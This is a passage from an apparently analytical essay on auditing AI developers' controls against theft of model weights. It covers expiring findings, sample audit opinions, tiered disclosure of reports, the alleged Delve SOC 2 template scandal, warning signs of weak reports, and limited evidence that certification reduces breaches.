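If the developer refused nothing, the examiner should write "none", because readers can't interpret a missing entry.

Brundage and colleagues suggest that a finding should expire when one of its assumptions fails, but this works only if someone notices the failure. Each expiry condition should therefore specify an event that leaves a record, the claims it affects and the person who must announce it. For example, if the developer moved the weights to new storage, the findings on the inventory, approvals and administrators would expire, but the finding on who was eligible for access would still hold. The developer could have two working days to tell the verifier about such an event, and the verifier would keep a public page showing which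 findings still hold.

Such events can quickly make a report out of date. Suppose they happen at random, twice a year on average. ANS Group's auditor signed 74 days after the period ended. With that delay, about 33% of reports would contain an expired finding on the day they were signed. A year after the period ended, only about 14% would be fully current. The report also needs a fixed expiry date, in case nobody notices a change.

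Sometimes an examiner learns that a finding was wrong from the start. For example, if the developer discovers in May that an administrator copied the weights the previous October, the examiner should withdraw the opinion and tell everyone who received it. To do this, the examiner needs a list of recipients.

### Two versions of one opinion

Suppose the examiner gives an opinion only on the headline promise, that no single person could copy weights out of the protected environment, and the August shutdown is the one serious deviation. An unqualified opinion, which accountants give when they find no material fault, might read:

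> In our opinion, the controls that management describes operated effectively, in all material respects, from 1 January to 31 December, so that no single person could copy model weights out of the protected environment. Part 4 lists our tests and their results.

A qualified opinion accepts the claim apart from a stated exception:

> From 11 to 19 August the storage system did not require a second approval, so one person could have copied model weights. We checked every recorded session and the outbound network traffic from those nine days and found no sign of a copy. In our opinion, except during those nine days, the controls that management describes operated effectively, in all material respects, from 1 January to 31 December, so that no single person could copy model weights out of the protected environment.

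Both versions contain the same facts, but they differ in whether the examiner considers the deviation material, meaning serious enough to affect a reasonable reader's decision. Readers of the unqualified version learn about the gap only if they reach part 4. An examiner could defend that version if another control had prevented copying on those nine days, such as a block on outgoing connections that no single administrator could lift, and the examiner had tested that control. Finding no sign of a copy isn't enough, because the promise concerns what one person *could* do.

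The qualified version is correct only if switching off the rule took two people. If one engineer could do it alone, that engineer could have done it on any day, so the promise was false all year. The examiner should then give an adverse opinion, which rejects the claim. If the developer refuses to release the history of changes, the examiner can't tell which case applies and should decline to give an opinion.

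Under American attestation standards, management can't avoid the qualification by rewriting its claim to admit the gap, because an examiner who finds a material fault must still qualify the opinion.

### Who gets which parts

A full report would help a thief, so different readers should get different versions.

| Readers | What they should receive |
|---|---|
| Public | Result for each claim, period, systems left out, deviations in general terms, which repairs passed a retest, auditor's name, findings that have expired |
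| Customers and insurers, under a confidentiality agreement | The above, plus the system description, populations, sample sizes and test results |
| Board | Everything, including causes, responsible managers and disputes between management and the examiner |
| Regulators | Everything, plus the chance to question the examiner and inspect the working papers |

Accountants already produce a public version of some reports. *Understanding SOC 3 Reports*, a guide from the audit firm Sensiba, explains that a SOC 3 report summarises a SOC 2 Type 2 report for general distribution. Companies display it as a seal of assurance. It leaves out the detailed tests and results, so a reader would not learn from it about nine days in August unless the auditor had qualified the opinion.

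Readers can check some features of a redacted report without seeing the missing text. The examiner should number every paragraph and replace each removed passage with a note giving its length, the reason for removing it and the claim it concerns. Totals also help readers see how much is missing. If the examiner states that the full report contains 14 deviations and the public version describes 11, readers know that three are missing and can tell from the notes which claims they affect.

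The fingerprints that protect the developer's logs can also protect the report. The examiner calculates one for each section of the full report and publishes the list. A customer who later receives section 4 in confidence recalculates its fingerprint, and a match shows that nobody has altered the section. But if a section contained only the number of days a control was off, anyone could discover it by calculating the fingerprint of each number from 1 to 365 until one matched. The examiner therefore adds a long random number to each section before calculating the fingerprint, and gives that number only to people who may read the section.

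Publishing the fingerprints would be useful in Illinois, where the developer keeps the unredacted report and no state body has an explicit right to it. If a court obtained the report four years later, the fingerprints would show whether it was the version the auditor delivered. They can't show whether a redaction was justified. Someone independent of the developer has to read both versions to judge that.

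### The Delve allegations

None of these precautions helps if nobody carried out the examination. In March 2026 an anonymous writer alleged that this was true of hundreds of security reports (DeepDelver, 2026, *Delve*). According to the writer, Delve, a start-up whose software helps companies prepare for SOC 2 and similar audits, had written auditors' conclusions itself and relied on audit firms to sign them without checking. The writer worked for a Delve customer and compared notes with people at other customers.

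The evidence came from a leaked spreadsheet that led to 494 SOC 2 reports, including drafts. DeepDelver found one passage about security software in 493 of them. *SOC 2 Is Broken. The Delve Scandal Is Showing Us How* (Chio, 2026), an opinion article by the head of a vendor-risk company, describes the 493 reports as nearly identical. One shared passage can't establish that, although DeepDelver also claims that the tests and conclusions matched throughout. DeepDelver says some drafts contained the auditor's verdict before the customer had described its systems. IANS Research's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) relays an allegation that conclusions existed before the observation periods had ended. If so, the auditor could not have based them on evidence from the whole period.

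According to DeepDelver, all 259 Type 2 reports in the leak contained the same sentence, with the same word missing, stating that the auditor could not test the control for security incidents because none had been reported. The lack of incidents proves little by itself. If each company had a 1% chance of a reportable incident in three months, there would be about a 7% chance that none of the 259 had one. But the reports also all recorded that no customer had left. If each company had even a 5% chance of losing a customer in three months, the chance that none of the 259 did would be about two in a million, assuming the companies were independent.

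Delve denies the accusations. Its *Response to Misleading Claims* states that independent, licensed auditors test the controls and issue the final reports, and that similar wording is expected when companies adopt standard controls. It describes the pre-filled policies and meeting minutes as templates for customers to edit. Standard controls could explain why many reports describe the same safeguards, but not why 259 companies would have the same events, or lack of events, during their audits. Unfinished drafts might explain some of the overlap, but DeepDelver says the published reports it compared with their drafts differed only in the signature.

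Delve's chief executive, Kaushik, later conceded in *Delve sets the record straight on anonymous attacks* that the company had grown quickly and fallen short of its own standard. Delve was removing some audit firms from its network, had halted automation that interacted with audits, and offered active customers free repeat audits. Kaushik also alleged that an attacker had bought the product under false pretences, stolen internal data and used it in a smear campaign that mixed fabricated claims with data taken out of context. The spreadsheet's contents could be genuine even if it was stolen, and Kaushik calls it Delve's own audit tracking spreadsheet.

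The Tech (2026), MIT's student newspaper, reported that the start-up investor Y Combinator had removed Delve from its programme, which a Delve founder described as "parting ways". Several customers announced they were moving to competitors (Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal*). On 21 May, Chio wrote that the allegations remained unproven.

In February, Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of ‘fast and easy’ threaten SOC credibility* (2026) reported accountants' warnings that vendors were putting the credibility of SOC reports at risk by promising faster, cheaper ones. The AICPA has since announced that it is looking into anonymous allegations about an unnamed vendor. It says it will act against members if it finds that auditors broke professional standards, lacked licences or had not enrolled in peer review.

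In peer review, other accountants inspect a firm's work, which AICPA's *Peer Review Summary* (2025) requires once every three years. Under guidance issued in May 2026, reading a single SOC 2 file is often not enough. Reviewers who see warning signs, such as implausibly quick audits, may select several files, often about five, and compare them. Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* (2026) adds that engagements with identical reports, risk assessments, sample sizes and tests do not meet professional standards.

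Comparing five reports would expose a firm that copied all of them. But if a firm copied only a fifth of its reports, a random sample of five would include two or more copies only about 26% of the time. A firm could also sign hundreds of reports in the three years between reviews, so readers need to make some checks of their own.

### Signs of a weak report

Companies advertise SOC 2 reports like certificates, but *The risks of quick-turn SOC engagements and what CPAs should know* (Journal of Accountancy, 2026) explains that a SOC 2 report is not a certification. Its value depends on what the auditor examined, so a reader can begin by comparing the scope that management claims with the tests the auditor lists. DeepDelver describes one company that claimed an examination of security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy, although its report contained tests only for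 security.

The period a report covers may be too short. DeepDelver describes three-month periods for Delve's customers, half the minimum HKICPA normally expects. If the invented developer's auditor had covered 90 consecutive days chosen at random, it would have had about a 64% chance of missing the August shutdown. If the developer had chosen the dates, it could have picked a period that excluded the shutdown.

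Generic wording is a warning sign in the description of the company's own systems and in the test results, which should be specific. It is less of a concern in the description of a control, because many companies use the same control and may describe it in the same words. A reader can check whether each sentence would still be true with another company's name in it, or compare the report with another that the same auditor signed. The reader can also pick one test and ask the auditor how large the population was, how they chose the sample and when they did the test. An auditor who carried out the test can answer from the working papers.

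A report without exceptions deserves a closer look, especially if it covers many controls. If an auditor tested 100 controls and each had a 2% chance of showing at least one deviation, a clean report would occur only about 13% of the time. Some careful companies will produce clean reports, so one doesn't prove that the audit was bad. Readers with reports on many suppliers can learn more by looking at them together. Mondaq's *The Delve Scandal* advises that "zero incidents" across dozens or hundreds of organisations should prompt scrutiny.

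Plante Moran's *Why a high-quality SOC examination report matters* (2026) recommends that readers who don't know the auditor check its licence and look up its latest peer review in an AICPA database. They can also ask for the peer-review report and whether the auditor has a contract with the company's software vendor. Contracts that limit an auditor's freedom to set the scope, obtain evidence or report problems threaten its independence, according to Journal of Accountancy's *SOC engagements* (2026). An unfamiliar auditor may still do good work, since a small specialist may know more about AI systems than a famous accounting firm. The AICPA database covers accounting firms, so readers would have to judge an evaluator such as METR by its methods, its earlier reports and any outside review of its work.

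### Are audited organisations breached less often?

Even a careful audit might not make a company harder to breach, and there is little evidence on the question. No controlled study appears to have compared breach rates at otherwise similar companies with and without a SOC 2 report. Research on ISO/IEC 27001 has mostly measured certification's effect on profits and share prices.

More data exist on PCI DSS, the security standard for companies that handle payment cards. Verizon, which both assesses companies against the standard and investigates breaches, reported in 2015 that none of the companies whose breaches it had investigated over ten years had been fully compliant when it was breached. This is weaker evidence for the standard than it looks, because the investigators judged compliance after they knew about the breach and had reason to look for a lapse. Verizon also found that only 28.6%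 of companies were still fully compliant less than a year after passing an assessment. At that rate, most breached companies would be non-compliant even if compliance offered no protection. The American retailer Target passed its assessment in September 2013, about two months before thieves began to steal some 40 million card numbers from it.

The British government reports that organisations with the controls in its basic security scheme, Cyber Essentials, make 92% fewer insurance claims. Some of that difference may arise because careful organisations are more likely to join. Suppose certification had no effect, and that half of companies were careful, with a 2% chance of a breach each year, and half were careless, with an 8% chance. If 60% of the careful companies and 20% of the careless ones sought a certificate, 3.5% of certified companies would suffer a breach each year, compared with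 6% of the others. Comparing the two groups would then wrongly suggest that certification reduced breaches by about 40%.

Selection can also work the other way, because the companies that most need to win trust may be the most eager to get a certificate. The economist Benjamin Edelman found that websites with a privacy seal from the company TRUSTe were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as websites without one. Audited companies may also keep better logs and so discover breaches that others would miss, which would make them look less secure.

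A study could avoid some of these problems by choosing at random which companies to audit. Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012) studied random workplace safety inspections in California, comparing 409 inspected workplaces with 409 similar ones that had been eligible but not chosen. They found that inspections reduced injuries by 9.4% and their cost by 26%. This is good evidence that outside checks can reduce harm, but California's inspectors could impose fines, and injuries don't adapt to inspections the way thieves do.

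Nobody could repeat that study with AI developers. If audits reduced the yearly chance of a breach from 5% to 4%, researchers would need about 6,700 companies in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. There are perhaps six leading developers, and thefts of model weights are much rarer than ordinary breaches.

### False confidence

Critics argue that audits can do harm by reassuring people who never read the results. Chio thinks buyers have been asking whether a supplier has a SOC 2 report when they should be asking whether it does what the report describes. If the allegations are true, the Delve case is an extreme example, because large customers apparently accepted the reports as part of their checks on suppliers.

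Solid evidence also shows that outside checks find faults, as the audits of American defence contractors and the summer pilot at OpenAI did. The evidence that companies then repair them is weaker. In OpenAI's case, the evaluators had not verified the patches.

An audit can reduce risk directly and still lead to a decision that increases it. Suppose that repairs prompted by an audit cut the yearly chance of theft from 4% to 3%. If a regulator then let the developer drop another safeguard because of the good result, and that safeguard had been halving the risk, the chance would rise to 6%, higher than before the audit. A regulator should therefore not relax a requirement because of an audit that didn't test defenses against the threat the requirement addresses.

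Developers can give readers more direct evidence of an audit's value by publishing how many faults the examiner found, how long each had existed and how many repairs passed a retest. A falling number of faults could mean better security or a less thorough search. To tell which, the board could have internal auditors plant ten harmless faults, such as an ownerless account with access only to a decoy file, before the examiner arrives. If the examiner found only four, the board would have good reason to think the examiner had missed real faults too.
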